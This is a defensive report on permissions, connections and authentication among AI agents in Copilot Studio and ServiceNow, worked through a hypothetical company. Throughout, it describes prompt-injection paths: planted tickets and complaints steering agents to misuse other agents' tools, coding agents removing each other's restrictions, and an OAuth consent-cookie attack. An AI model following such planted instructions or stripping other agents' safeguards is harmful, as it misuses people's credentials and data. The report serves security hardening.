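A company can also separate agents into groups. In Copilot Studio these groups are environments, and agents in different environments can't connect to each other. According to Microsoft, administrators can also limit how many people a maker may share an agent with. This indirectly limits connections, because a maker can connect only to agents that they own or that someone has shared with them.

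ServiceNow groups agents into teams. AppOmni found that agents on the same chat assistant share a team by default. This may still be true, since ServiceNow's *Verify AI agent is enabled in Virtual Agent*, from March 2026, tells administrators to look for a newly enabled agent in a single default workflow. If AppOmni's records agent had been on a separate team, the agent that read the planted ticket would not have found an agent to update records for it. AppOmni acknowledges that an agent that follows an injection could still misuse the capabilities of the other agents on its team.

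ServiceNow has a separate switch that lets agents from other companies find and call its agents over A2A, after they authenticate with a token or key.

| Product | Setting | What it cuts off | Documented default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Let other agents connect | Calls from other agents in the environment | On, so calls can arrive |
| Copilot Studio | Environment | Connections to Copilot Studio agents elsewhere | Always applies |
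| ServiceNow | Discoverable | Selection of this agent by the orchestrator | On at publication, according to AppOmni in 2025 |
| ServiceNow | Team | Discovery of agents outside the team | One shared team per assistant, according to AppOmni in 2025 |
| ServiceNow | Discovery in Virtual Agent | All agents in the chatbot | A router decides |
| ServiceNow | Third-party access | Calls from outside agents over A2A | Not stated; an administrator can turn access on |

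### Which agents to close before publication

The Microsoft advice that ZDNET reported covers only agents with unauthenticated tools or sensitive knowledge. Zenity Labs' rule of thumb is to disable the feature on every agent before publishing it. A maker who wants to turn it back on should first make sure the agent has no unauthenticated tools, no business knowledge and no topics that reach business data.

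Both rules would close Larkfield's support agent, because requesters can use its email tool without signing in. An agent that nobody has examined would stay open under Microsoft's advice but closed under Zenity's. Zenity's rule is safer for a busy maker, who may not know that a document added months ago contains salaries.

### Counting the connections

If each of *n* agents may call every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible connections, counting each direction separately. Twenty agents have 20 × 19 = 380. If a company splits them into four separate groups of five, each group has 5 × 4 = 20, for a total of 80, which is 79% fewer. A twenty-first agent would add 10 possible connections if it joined one of these groups, compared with 40 without the split.

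These figures assume that any agent can both make and receive calls. Microsoft forbids chains of connected agents in Copilot Studio, so each agent there can either make or receive calls, but not both. Twenty agents can therefore have at most 10 × 10 = 100 connections at once, or 4 × (2 × 3) = 24 if they are split into four groups of five.

The count shows how many pairs somebody would have to review, and how many other agents a compromised agent could try to call directly. It is a poor measure of risk because it weights every connection equally. Larkfield's three agents have six possible connections. If Larkfield cut all of them except the one from the help agent to the support agent, the count would fall by 83%, but a website visitor could still reach Dana's mailbox.

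The count also leaves out chains, through which a single connection between groups can undo much of the benefit of separation. Suppose agents can pass requests on, and somebody adds one connection from an agent in group A to an agent in group B. The number of direct connections rises only from 80 to 81, but all five agents in A can now reach all five in B. The number of pairs in which one agent can reach another, directly or through others, therefore rises from 80 to 105.

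How a company chooses the groups matters more than how many it has. AppOmni recommends a team for each task, containing only the agents that task needs. *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead groups agents by role, capability and risk. It allows only documented paths between groups and lists running all agents as a single trust zone among common problems. A team for handling complaints might include an agent that reads strangers' messages and one that pays refunds. AWS's criteria would probably separate them, but the company would then need to provide and guard a path between the two groups to pay any refunds.

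### Whether connections should start open or closed

In its write-up, Zenity Labs addresses its advice to makers and doesn't ask Microsoft to change the default. ZDNET explicitly called for agents to start closed, in an article that drew on Jonathan Wall, chief executive of Runloop, which sells a platform for running agents. Wall argued for least privilege, the principle that an agent should start with access to almost nothing and gain only what its job requires.

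ZDNET suggested to Microsoft that open connections were not secure by default. Microsoft (2024) defines "secure by default" as protections that are "enabled and enforced by default, require no extra effort, and are not optional". An open connection setting does not fit that definition well, though Microsoft could answer that the environment boundary and the sharing requirement are also protections and apply from the start.

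Microsoft's objection that switching connections off for everyone would break customers' work is weaker, because it doesn't apply if connections are off by default only for new agents. Existing connections would keep working, and a maker who wanted a new one could turn the setting on. Microsoft's argument that administrators can decide is also only partly right. Administrators can control environments and sharing, but the connection option is on each agent's own settings page, where the maker probably decides.

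The best available evidence on how often people change defaults concerns multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that while this protection was optional for Microsoft's business customers, only about 9% of their users ever encountered it, by the most optimistic measure. Microsoft then turned it on, as part of a package called security defaults, for more than 60,000 new tenants. Another 5,000 or so opted in, and only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use more detailed controls. Microsoft later reported that 94% of 20 million customers on free tenants had kept the package.

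The 9% counts users and the other figures count organisations, so comparing them doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it does strongly suggest that most customers keep the default setting. Defaults may affect connections somewhat differently, because a second login step is a nuisance people accept for safety, whereas a maker may want another agent's help. That difference is a reason to start with agents closed. A maker who needs a closed agent will notice that the connection doesn't work and ask its owner to open it, but an owner whose agent is open by mistake may never notice.

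It is less certain how much a better default would improve security. *Microsoft to Roll Out Security Defaults to All Microsoft Customers* (Comeau, 2022) cites Microsoft's figure that organisations with security defaults were 80% less likely to be compromised than tenants overall. Those organisations probably differed from the rest in size and in how attractive they were to attackers. The figure also concerns stolen logins, which a connection setting does not prevent.

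A vendor can also require people to choose a setting instead of giving them a default. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes an update that requires makers to set who may discover and use an agent before they can save it. The setting covers people, not calling agents, but Microsoft could require makers to make a similar choice about connections. ServiceNow does set a default for whether some agents run at all. According to its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, the company now turns some agents on automatically for new customers and leaves existing customers' settings alone. Microsoft could likewise limit a new default to new agents, closing their connections without breaking anyone's current work.

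### An agent built to be shared

Switching connections off could make things worse when an agent does a job that other teams need. Suppose several departments at Larkfield want their agents to send email from the official address, which Dana's support agent already does well. If Dana refuses connections, each department may build its own email tool. Larkfield would then have several agents with a stored login, and any of their makers could publish one carelessly.

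Dana needs a list of approved callers, but the documented option in Copilot Studio only accepts connections or refuses them. Larkfield could come close by moving the support agent and its approved callers into a separate environment, though a department whose agent had to stay elsewhere would still need its own copy of the support agent. Anyone who could use an approved caller could also reach the support agent through it, so if the public help agent were approved, every website visitor would again have a route to Dana's login.

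ServiceNow can also check a user's access while leaving the connection on. Its *Create an AI agent* explains that if the user lacks access to even one agent in a workflow, the whole run stops before the first agent starts. A check like this would stop an anonymous visitor while letting staff through. It would not have stopped AppOmni's planted-ticket attack, because the administrator who unknowingly triggered it had access to both agents.

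### Two agents that share a ticket

Agents can also affect each other without an agent connection between them. Suppose Larkfield ran two more agents on ServiceNow, on separate teams. A complaints agent files summaries of customers' messages as tickets, and a refund agent starts whenever a certain kind of ticket appears. ServiceNow's instructions for creating agents cover both the tool this needs, which creates or updates records, and the trigger, which starts an agent when a record meets set conditions.

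1. A stranger sends a complaint with instructions hidden in it.
2. The complaints agent copies some of that text into a new ticket.
3. The ticket meets the refund agent's conditions, and the refund agent starts.
4. The refund agent reads the ticket and may follow the stranger's instructions with its own tools.

Hiding the refund agent or moving it to another team would change nothing, because the complaints agent never looks for it. It is also harder to tell whose authority applies, because a ServiceNow trigger can give the agent the permissions of a user named in a field of the record, such as the person who closed the ticket. If the complaints agent can write to that field, it may be able to influence whose permissions the refund agent gets. This follows from the documented settings, but nobody is known to have demonstrated it as an attack.

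However, agents can affect each other without a dedicated connection. In Google's repository, the triage agent started the maintainers' agent by posting a comment, and Google had no agent connection to switch off. The coding agents that Johann Rehberger studied could remove each other's restrictions by editing settings files on the same computer.

ServiceNow limits loops in which agents keep triggering each other. By default, once five runs have updated the same record within 15 minutes, it aborts further matching runs. This limit would not stop the stranger's complaint, which only has to trigger the refund agent once.

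To close this path, Larkfield would have to stop the complaints agent from writing the tickets that the refund agent reads. That would be easy if the agents shared tickets by accident, but they need them to do their work. Larkfield could instead have the complaints agent record only an order number and a category chosen from a fixed list, so that the stranger's instructions could not get into the ticket. Somebody would first have to notice that the two agents share tickets, which a list of agent connections would not show.

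## Auditing what each agent can reach

Before Larkfield decides which connections to close, it needs to know what people can do through each agent. That depends on the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can cause to happen, including through other agents it can reach. The agent's own list of tools is a poor guide to these permissions. The help agent might have one tool, which searches the public product pages, and its list would stay the same after somebody connected the help agent to the agent with access to Dana's mailbox.

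*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that authority should not build up as agents delegate work along a chain. It finds that no widely deployed authorisation system fully prevents this, so for now a company has to work out its agents' effective permissions itself.

### Calculating effective permissions

Draw each agent as a point, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can give the second a task. For an agent a, let R(a) contain a itself and every agent that a can reach by following the arrows. Three more sets describe the permissions:

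- F(b) is what agent b's tools can do with a fixed login, such as the maker's or the agent's own.
- S(b) is what b's tools can do when they use the login of the person asking.
- H(u) is what person u may already do with their own accounts.

When u sends a request to a, the effective permissions are

E(a, u) = the union, over every agent b in R(a), of F(b) ∪ (S(b) ∩ H(u))

The formula combines every action that a fixed login allows with the end-user actions that u's own accounts permit. Removing H(u) from the result leaves the actions that u has gained. These can only come from the F(b) sets, so a reviewer who is short of time should start with the fixed logins.

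Suppose the help agent at first connects only to the records agent. For a website visitor with no account, the help agent's effective permissions include only the product search. For a customer-service employee who signs in, they also include reading and updating customer files, which the employee could already do. A colleague then connects the help agent to the support agent, and both the visitor and the employee can now send email as Dana through the help agent. The help agent's settings show the support agent's name, but not that the support agent's email tool runs on Dana's login.

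The next table shows who can send email as Dana by any route. The warehouse employee can use the public help agent but not the support agent.

| Situation | Website visitor | Warehouse employee | Customer-service employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new connection | No | No | Yes, by asking the support agent directly |
| After the new connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After, but without the link to the records agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
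| After, but with the new connection removed | No | No | Yes |
| After, but with the email tool on the user's own login | No | No | No |

Changing the email tool's login removes the most access, because it also covers people who can reach the tool without the connection. However, support email would then come from employees' own mailboxes, and visitors would get no manuals by email. If Larkfield measures access by the number of people who have it, removing the connection works almost as well, because visitors far outnumber customer-service staff.

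Copilot Studio doesn't allow chains of connected agents, so an agent there can reach only the agents it connects to directly. On a platform that allows chains, the support agent might also call an agent that pays refunds using the finance manager's login. A single new connection from the help agent to the support agent would then let visitors obtain refunds as well as send email, and the colleague who added it might not know the refund agent exists.

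The calculation can overstate the danger, because the support agent's model may refuse a request or a sign-in requirement may block it. It can also understate the danger. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate model, points out that following arrows alone handles joint requirements badly and leaves out the power to reconfigure a system. If one agent requests refunds and another approves them, neither permission is enough to issue a refund, but an agent that can reach both may be able to obtain one. Marcus, as an editor, could add an arrow missing from today's drawing. Larkfield should also draw an arrow wherever one agent writes tickets or files that another acts on.

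### From the calculation to an audit

An audit collects the facts that the formula needs and then asks the owners whether they meant the result.

1. **List the agents and their owners.** In Copilot Studio, administrators can use the Power Platform Inventory, which shows agents in all environments with their owners and signs of use. It can't show agents that staff run elsewhere without permission. In Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report, 29% of employees said they used unsanctioned agents for work.
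2. **List the connections in both directions.** A maker can see which agents their own agent calls, but Zenity Labs found no list of the agents that call it. An administrator can build one by collecting the outgoing connections of every agent in the environment and reversing them, because Copilot Studio agents connect only within an environment.
3. **Record whose login each tool uses.** This appears under "Additional details" in a tool's settings. Microsoft also publishes ready-made searches for Defender, its security product, that find agents and MCP tools running on a maker's login.
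4. **Record who may chat with each agent and who may edit it.** People who chat with an agent use its permissions, while editors can change them. On ServiceNow, according to the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, a company sets who may find or start an agent separately from what data the agent can reach once it runs, so a reviewer has to check both.
5. **Mark what nobody uses.** Microsoft's searches look for published agents that have been dormant for 30 days, since other people and agents can still call them. A reviewer shouldn't rely on an agent's activity tab here, because an agent that other agents call all day may look idle.
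6. **Calculate the effective permissions for each kind of person.** Start with people who need no account, and ask the owner of each fixed login whether those people should have its powers.

For the last step, Zenity Labs suggests asking three questions about each sensitive tool. Should every current and future member of the environment have it? Should every user on each of the agent's channels be able to run it? Would the tool, as now configured, be harmless if an attacker called it? If any answer is no, Zenity advises requiring users to authenticate to the tool. At Larkfield, the reviewer would catch the email tool with the second question only by counting the help agent's website as one of the support agent's channels, a link the arrows are meant to show.

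### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

Microsoft's February 2026 post on ten common misconfigurations is a useful checklist for the third, fourth and fifth steps, but it covers agents one at a time. The right-hand column below applies the reachability model to Microsoft's list.

| Misconfiguration | What a connection adds |
|---|---|
| Agent shared with the whole organisation or broad groups | Everyone in the group gains the fixed logins of the agents it calls |
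| No authentication | Anonymous visitors gain them too |
| Direct web requests with risky settings | More people can trigger a request that avoids the usual controls |
| Email whose recipient the model chooses, or that goes to outside addresses | Text that the calling agent has read can influence the recipient |
| Dormant agents, connections or actions | A forgotten agent comes within reach of a busy one |
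| Tools on the maker's login | The calling agent's users inherit the maker's permissions |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Callers can use whatever the key opens, though the connection doesn't reveal the key |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | Callers reach the tools' data, if the tools use a fixed login |
| A model that plans its own steps without instructions | The called agent has no stated purpose against which to judge a request |
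| Agents whose owners have left | Nobody is responsible for noticing or refusing the connection |

A connection between agents makes nearly all ten problems on Microsoft's list worse, but the combination of missing authentication and a maker's login matters most. Microsoft's example is a help-desk agent that has no sign-in and uses an MCP tool to read an internal database. That agent has more than half of the ten problems and would probably alarm a reviewer who opened it.

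At Larkfield, the same combination is spread over two agents. A scan would flag the help agent for having no sign-in, and its owner could reasonably reply that the agent is meant to be public. It would also flag the support agent for using Dana's login, and Dana could reasonably reply that support email has to come from the official address. A reviewer who didn't know the agents were connected might approve both.

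Microsoft suggests limiting email tools to approved domains or fixed recipients. This works well for an agent that sends internal alerts, but Larkfield's customers have email addresses at many different domains, so Dana's tool would need some other limit.

### The missing activity records

A permissions audit shows only what agents could do, so Larkfield also needs records of what they did. Zenity Labs' test of connected agents found a gap in such records, since the call appeared only in the calling agent's activity tab.

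This makes incidents harder to investigate. If customers complained about strange messages from Dana, an investigator would check the support agent's records and find no request that explained them. The explanation would be in the calling agent's records, but the investigator wouldn't know which agent that was.

Zenity's Michael Bargury told ZDNET that security "has to start with detailed tracing" and called the gap "a major blind spot". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, "does not, on its own, produce alerts for every cross-agent exploit". Customers have to set up other monitoring for that. Bargury was asking for a record of events, while Microsoft's reply was about alerts, which flag events that look suspicious.

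Microsoft's *Review agent activity* explains part of the gap. Makers see only their own conversations with an agent and those in which the agent used their credentials. By that description, Dana should see calls that ran on her login, but the page doesn't mention calls from connected agents.

#### What Entra Agent ID adds

Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own entry in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities and logins. Copilot Studio names the agent's owner as its sponsor. Microsoft offers a workflow that transfers the role to somebody else if the sponsor changes jobs or leaves. If Marcus had been an agent's sponsor, his departure could have prompted Larkfield to deal with that agent.

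Administrators can also see a list of the connectors (Microsoft's packaged links to services such as email) that an agent uses. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, the list leaves out MCP servers, connectors that a company has built itself, and tools that call a web interface directly. It covers only the connectors configured on that agent, so it doesn't show the agent's effective permissions.

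According to the same page, administrators can set conditions on an agent's identity, such as blocking it from certain networks. So far Microsoft enforces these conditions only when the agent runs in Teams, so they wouldn't help with an agent on a public website.

Agent identities also appear in the sign-in and audit logs, where Microsoft marks whether an agent took part in an event. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies must update their existing alerts to recognise these marks. Agents created before 18 March 2026, or before the company opted in, may have no identity. Microsoft tells companies to rebuild these agents if they want them to have one, although its page on app registration says Microsoft will migrate them automatically later.

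An agent's identity doesn't establish who asked the agent to act. A tool that uses a person's stored login can also keep using it after the agent gets its own identity.

#### Whether the gap has closed

Microsoft's records have improved since Zenity's test, but its documentation doesn't show that the gap has closed. Microsoft's *Open the Hood*, a guide to reading transcripts, says that these transcripts, the fullest record of a conversation, include requests to connected agents and the replies. Copilot Studio keeps transcripts for 30 days by default and leaves out some answers based on sensitive documents. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* says that an agent's analytics page counts calls to its connected agents and how many succeed. Both documents describe the calling agent's records, which already showed the call in Zenity's test.

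A newer system may help with auditing on the called agent's side. Copilot Studio now automatically sends a record of each agent invocation and tool call to Agent 365, Microsoft's central service for managing agents. The record includes the agent, the tool and, if the agent is acting on someone's behalf, that person. In Microsoft's published sample records, the caller is always a human, never another agent. Companies can also export such records to Azure's monitoring tools, according to the Microsoft notice that itelio reproduced.

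Agent 365 records only sessions in which the user has signed in. It also excludes agents that serve several companies and agents whose names are longer than 42 characters. The sign-in limit matters most here, because a stranger who reached Dana's mailbox through the public help agent might leave no record in Agent 365.

The separate audit log is better at showing changes to an agent than its use by other agents. Microsoft lists events for sharing an agent, changing its authentication, adding components and users' conversations, but none for calls between agents. Larkfield can check in a few minutes whether calls between its own agents are recorded, by sending a harmless request through a connection and looking for it in both agents' records.

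### How common the problems are

The best figures are for MCP servers, because researchers can find these on the internet and test them. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected devices. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, they found one false match.

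| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the survey doesn't show that two in five companies leave their data open. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. The survey also couldn't cover servers on companies' private networks, which may be stricter, or more lax because their owners feel safe.

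Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. They included only servers that let new client programs register automatically and that they could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for other OAuth servers.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth. Some of those servers may have used a fixed key instead, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is the 69.55% without OAuth, not the 40.55% without any authentication. The two samples also differ, because Padilla found servers through eleven sources, including software registries. Padilla lists an affiliation with the security organisation CobaltoSec.

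Evidence on excess permissions is much thinner, and most of it isn't about agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. In the paper's example of an agent, a user asks it to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has signed in with a common type of broad token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

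The only data on agents inside companies come from surveys, which record what managers believe or admit. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) gives more of its results: 94% were confident that their agents stayed within scope, 32.7% had put least privilege into practice, and 46% could not fully track what their agents had done in the past 30 days. If the figures cover the same companies, at least 59% were confident despite having seen an agent overstep, which makes it hard to take any answer about confidence seriously.

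*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes another survey, in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% could audit every action. Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report found that 47% of organisations had dedicated security controls for generative AI. Microsoft sells such controls, so it benefits if organisations without them feel exposed. None of these surveys counts agents or measures their effective permissions.

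### What a permission audit misses

An audit can find access that somebody shouldn't have, but not harmful use of legitimate access. Larkfield's customer-service staff need to read customer files. If one of them asks the records agent for a neighbour's address, the agent opens the file with the right login, using access that passed the audit. Likewise, permission to email customers allows sending both a kettle manual and a false product recall.

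The calculation also assumes that the person's identity is genuine. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the attacker impersonated an administrator, so an audit would have listed the attacker's powers under the administrator's name, where they would have seemed appropriate.

Audits also go out of date, sometimes quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 MCP servers in one scan, and three days later 41.6% of them had disappeared. A company's internal agents probably change more slowly, but publishing one new agent can change the effective permissions of many others if agents discover one another automatically. Larkfield would do better to recalculate these permissions whenever somebody publishes an agent or changes a tool's login than to wait for an annual review.

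Under the formula, a stranger who writes a complaint can reach almost nothing. But an agent working with an employee's permissions may follow instructions planted in the complaint, as an agent with an administrator's permissions did with AppOmni's planted ticket. Larkfield should therefore also calculate E(a, u) for every agent that reads text from outsiders, with u as the agent's user who has the most permissions.

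## Authenticating each tool call

Larkfield can learn from an audit that strangers send email through Dana's login, but somebody then has to change the login that the tool uses. Tool-level authentication means establishing at the tool, for each call, on whose behalf the call is made. Larkfield's email tool already does part of this, because the mail service checks a token every time the agent sends a message. But the token identifies Dana rather than the stranger who asked for the email.

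### Checks that leave the question open

Signing in to an agent is a separate check from authenticating its tool calls. If Larkfield makes staff sign in before they can chat with the support agent, the agent's software can tell which employee is asking, but the mail service still receives Dana's token. Microsoft controls the two separately. A preview setting lets administrators decide how people must sign in to agents, and a published agent that breaks the rule stops answering users until its settings comply. An administrator could choose the strictest sign-in option and still let agents call tools with their makers' logins.

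Authenticating one agent to another doesn't identify the website visitor either. A token or a signed agent card can show the support agent only that the help agent is calling. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* repeats a consultancy's definition of authentication as "verifying the identity of agents and systems involved in communication". Each system in Larkfield's chain correctly identifies the system that calls it, so the chain could satisfy that definition and still send a stranger's email as if it came from Dana.

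Authorisation follows authentication. After the records tool verifies that a request comes from an employee called Priya, it must still check whether she may open the file she wants. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance, a common mistake is to let the permissions written in a token replace this check.

### One call on the user's login

Suppose Priya, who works in customer service, asks the records agent for an order's delivery address. The records tool runs on an MCP server that follows the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

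1. The agent calls the tool without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the agent's software where to find Larkfield's login service and what access the call needs.
2. The software opens the login service in Priya's browser and names the records tool as the place where it will use the token.
3. Priya signs in and allows the access. The login service issues a signed token.
4. The agent repeats the call with the token attached.
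5. The server checks the token, then decides whether Priya may open that customer's file.

| Part of the token | In Priya's case | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Larkfield's login service | An attacker making tokens with a login service of their own |
| Intended recipient, or audience | The records tool | Somebody reusing a token meant for the mail service |
| Expiry | One hour after issue | A thief using a copied token indefinitely |
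| Scope | Reading customer files | The agent changing a file with a token for reading |
| Subject | Priya | The tool applying another person's permissions |

If the token has expired or is invalid, the server must refuse the call. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should specify the missing permission so that the agent's software can ask Priya for it. Priya doesn't have to sign in for every call, because the software attaches the same token to each web request until the token expires.

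The tool must take Priya's identity only from the token, because the model fills in the other details of a call and an attacker may be able to influence what it writes. For example, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have kept no sessions since July, so a server that needs to remember a half-finished task gives the agent a reference number to send back. The MCP guidance forbids servers from treating possession of that number as authentication. It recommends storing each task under the user named in the token, so that somebody who guesses Priya's number still can't open her task.

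These rules apply only to servers that support authorisation, which is optional in MCP. The survey by Zhou and colleagues suggests that current practice falls well short of them.

### A token for the next service

Suppose the records tool has to look up a parcel's location in a separate shipping service. Priya's token names the records tool as its recipient, so the shipping service should reject it. The tool could log in to the shipping service as itself, but the login-software company Auth0 points out that the service could then identify only the application making the call.

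Token exchange keeps Priya's identity in the next call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the general method, which engineers usually call RFC 8693 after its number in the internet standards series. Microsoft has its own version, the on-behalf-of flow, which makes the same trade with a different request format:

1. The agent sends the records tool token A, which identifies Priya and names the records tool as its recipient.
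2. The records tool sends token A to the login service, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the shipping service.
3. The login service checks both and issues token B, which identifies Priya and names the shipping service.
4. The records tool presents token B, and the shipping service applies Priya's permissions.

Without the tool's proof of its own identity in step 2, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who had stolen token A could trade it for more tokens. The exchange leaves token A valid, and cancelling token A later doesn't automatically cancel token B. Giving token B a short life limits the damage. It lasts one minute in the standard's example and about 54 minutes in Microsoft's sample.

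Token B can name both Priya and the tool acting for her, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, or only Priya, which they call impersonation. With impersonation, the shipping service can't tell the tool from her. Impersonation in this sense isn't an attack, because the login service has allowed it. But Larkfield would be wise to prefer tokens that name both, so that an investigator could distinguish what Priya did herself from what software did for her.

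Microsoft says the on-behalf-of flow works only for human users, so a service can't exchange an application's own token for a user's. If Larkfield's help agent calls the support agent with a machine credential, no later exchange in the chain can recover the identity of the person who asked.

#### Why MCP forbids forwarding a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the records tool from forwarding token A to a shipping service, although that would be simpler if the service accepted it. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and must use a separate token when it calls another service.

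The project gives several reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others. The shipping service might assume that the records tool had already checked the token. Its logs might also show the wrong source for the request. A caller who sent the token directly to the shipping service could avoid any limits set by the records tool.

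However, the rule doesn't specify whose authority the separate token carries. An MCP server could reject every token meant for another service and identify Priya correctly, but then call the mail service with Dana's stored login. It would be a confused deputy even though it complied with the ban on forwarding tokens.

A token can also pass every check when the wrong person holds it. Some MCP servers relay requests to an outside service and use one fixed application name there, whichever program is calling. Once a user has approved that name, the outside login service may store a cookie in the user's browser and stop requesting approval. An attacker can then register their own program with the MCP server and get the user to click a link. Because the cookie is present, the login service skips the approval step, and the attacker gains access to the user's account. The Model Context Protocol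 guidance therefore requires these servers to get the user's approval separately for each program. The July version also discourages the open registration that the attack relies on, though servers may still support it.

### Copilot Studio's defaults and warnings

Microsoft's pages appear to disagree about whether Copilot Studio uses the maker's login by default, partly because they describe different defaults.

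| Question | Microsoft's documented answer |
|---|---|
| Which logins may a maker choose for a tool? | Both, unless an administrator removes one |
| Which is selected for a new connector or automated flow? | End-user credentials |
| Which do event triggers use? | The maker's, with an end-user option announced as a preview for July 2026 |
| Does Copilot Studio block maker credentials? | Only after an administrator turns the block on |

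Sources still disagree about whose credentials tools use by default. Microsoft's page on security warnings gives end-user credentials as the default for connectors and flows, but its February post on misconfigurations says that certain tools default to the maker's login, without listing them. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, reports in *Inside Copilot Studio* that the product "often selects maker-provided credentials as the default when setting up tools". It doesn't count the cases, and may have tested an earlier version. End-user credentials seem to be the default for connectors and flows, but there are probably exceptions, so a maker should check each tool.

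Copilot Studio warns makers before they publish if they have switched a tool to their own login, removed the sign-in requirement or shared the agent with the whole organisation. None of these warnings covers connections between agents. Dana would see a warning about the email tool, but nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that she would see one when a colleague connected the public help agent.

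Microsoft says that makers of agents with event triggers also see a warning, although triggers have had no alternative to the author's login. People may learn to click past a warning that appears even when they have no other choice.

An administrator can take the decision away from makers by blocking maker-provided credentials across an environment or a group of environments. Microsoft scheduled this control for general release in August 2026, after a preview that its *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) dates to September 2025. Microsoft says that turning it on switches every tool of every agent there to end-user credentials, including agents already published. The control also covers stored keys for outside services and Power Automate flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool, so a maker can't keep the old arrangement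 by moving Dana's login into a flow.

If Larkfield turned the block on, website visitors would get no manuals by email, because they have no account to sign in with.

### Work that runs with no user present

With maker credentials blocked, Larkfield would lose scheduled tasks as well as the manuals. Suppose it also has a delivery agent that runs at two every morning and emails customers whose parcels are late. The email tool would require a sign-in, and the run would fail because no user would be there to complete it. Microsoft states that all triggers must involve an active user when maker credentials are blocked.

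The block applies to whole environments, so Larkfield could keep the delivery agent in an environment without the block and put every agent that people talk to in a separate one with it. Copilot Studio agents can't connect across environments, so this would also stop the help agent from calling the delivery agent. But the nightly emails would still use Dana's login, and anyone who could edit the delivery agent could use that login too.

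**The user's login, stored for later.** A login service can issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens after the user has gone. Jones and colleagues allow for this, and according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an agent's background processes can use such a token. Microsoft wrote in *Add an event trigger* in June that Copilot Studio triggers could use only the maker's account. According to a later notice that itelio reproduced, triggers that run in the background on end-user credentials would be in public preview from 30 July. It is unclear whether these triggers work where an administrator has blocked maker credentials.

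This is safer than using Dana's login if each employee's agent handles only that employee's work. But the login is still stored, so the agent can use it when the employee isn't watching. An agent that reads incoming email overnight with Priya's permissions could follow instructions that a stranger planted in a message. This approach also suits the late-parcel emails badly, because they aren't any particular employee's work.

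Larkfield could give the delivery agent **its own identity**, an account that can only send email from an address for delivery notices. This suits work that the company itself wants done. *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a ready-made search that finds MCP tools running on a maker's login, recommends replacing that login with a managed identity. The cloud platform then stores the agent's credential and changes it automatically, so no maker has a password to copy into an agent.

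The agent's account has to have narrow permissions, but it may start with broad ones. For calls that span a whole organisation, Microsoft recommends application permissions, which belong to a program and need no user's consent. An organisation-wide email permission would be worse than Dana's login. Agents can also inherit permissions from a shared template in Microsoft's identity system. This saves administrators work, but a permission that one agent needs may then be given to every other agent built from the template. Everyone who can reach the agent also still shares its account.

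The delivery agent could prepare the emails overnight without sending them, and an employee could sign in and send them in the morning. Customers would hear about late parcels a few hours later, which seems a minor drawback, but a company whose agent blocks stolen payment cards couldn't wait until morning.

### The same calls under three logins

The table below compares these logins at Larkfield. It assumes that Dana may send support email and read customer files, that Priya may read customer files, and that the agent's own account may only send support email. "Succeeds" means the login permits the call, though the model might still refuse to make it.

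| Call | Dana's login | Login of the person asking | The agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor asks for a kettle manual by email | Succeeds | Fails, no staff account | Succeeds |
| A visitor asks the agent to email a false product recall to a stranger | Succeeds | Fails, no staff account | Succeeds |
| A visitor asks for another customer's address | Succeeds | Fails, no staff account | Fails |
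| Priya asks for a customer's address | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Priya asks for a summary of a complaint, which contains a planted request for a customer's address | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The delivery agent emails customers overnight | Succeeds | Fails, nobody to sign in | Succeeds |

In every column, the manual has the same result as the false recall, and Priya's own request for an address has the same result as the one a stranger planted in a complaint. A login can distinguish between users and keep access to email separate from access to customer files, but it can't distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one.

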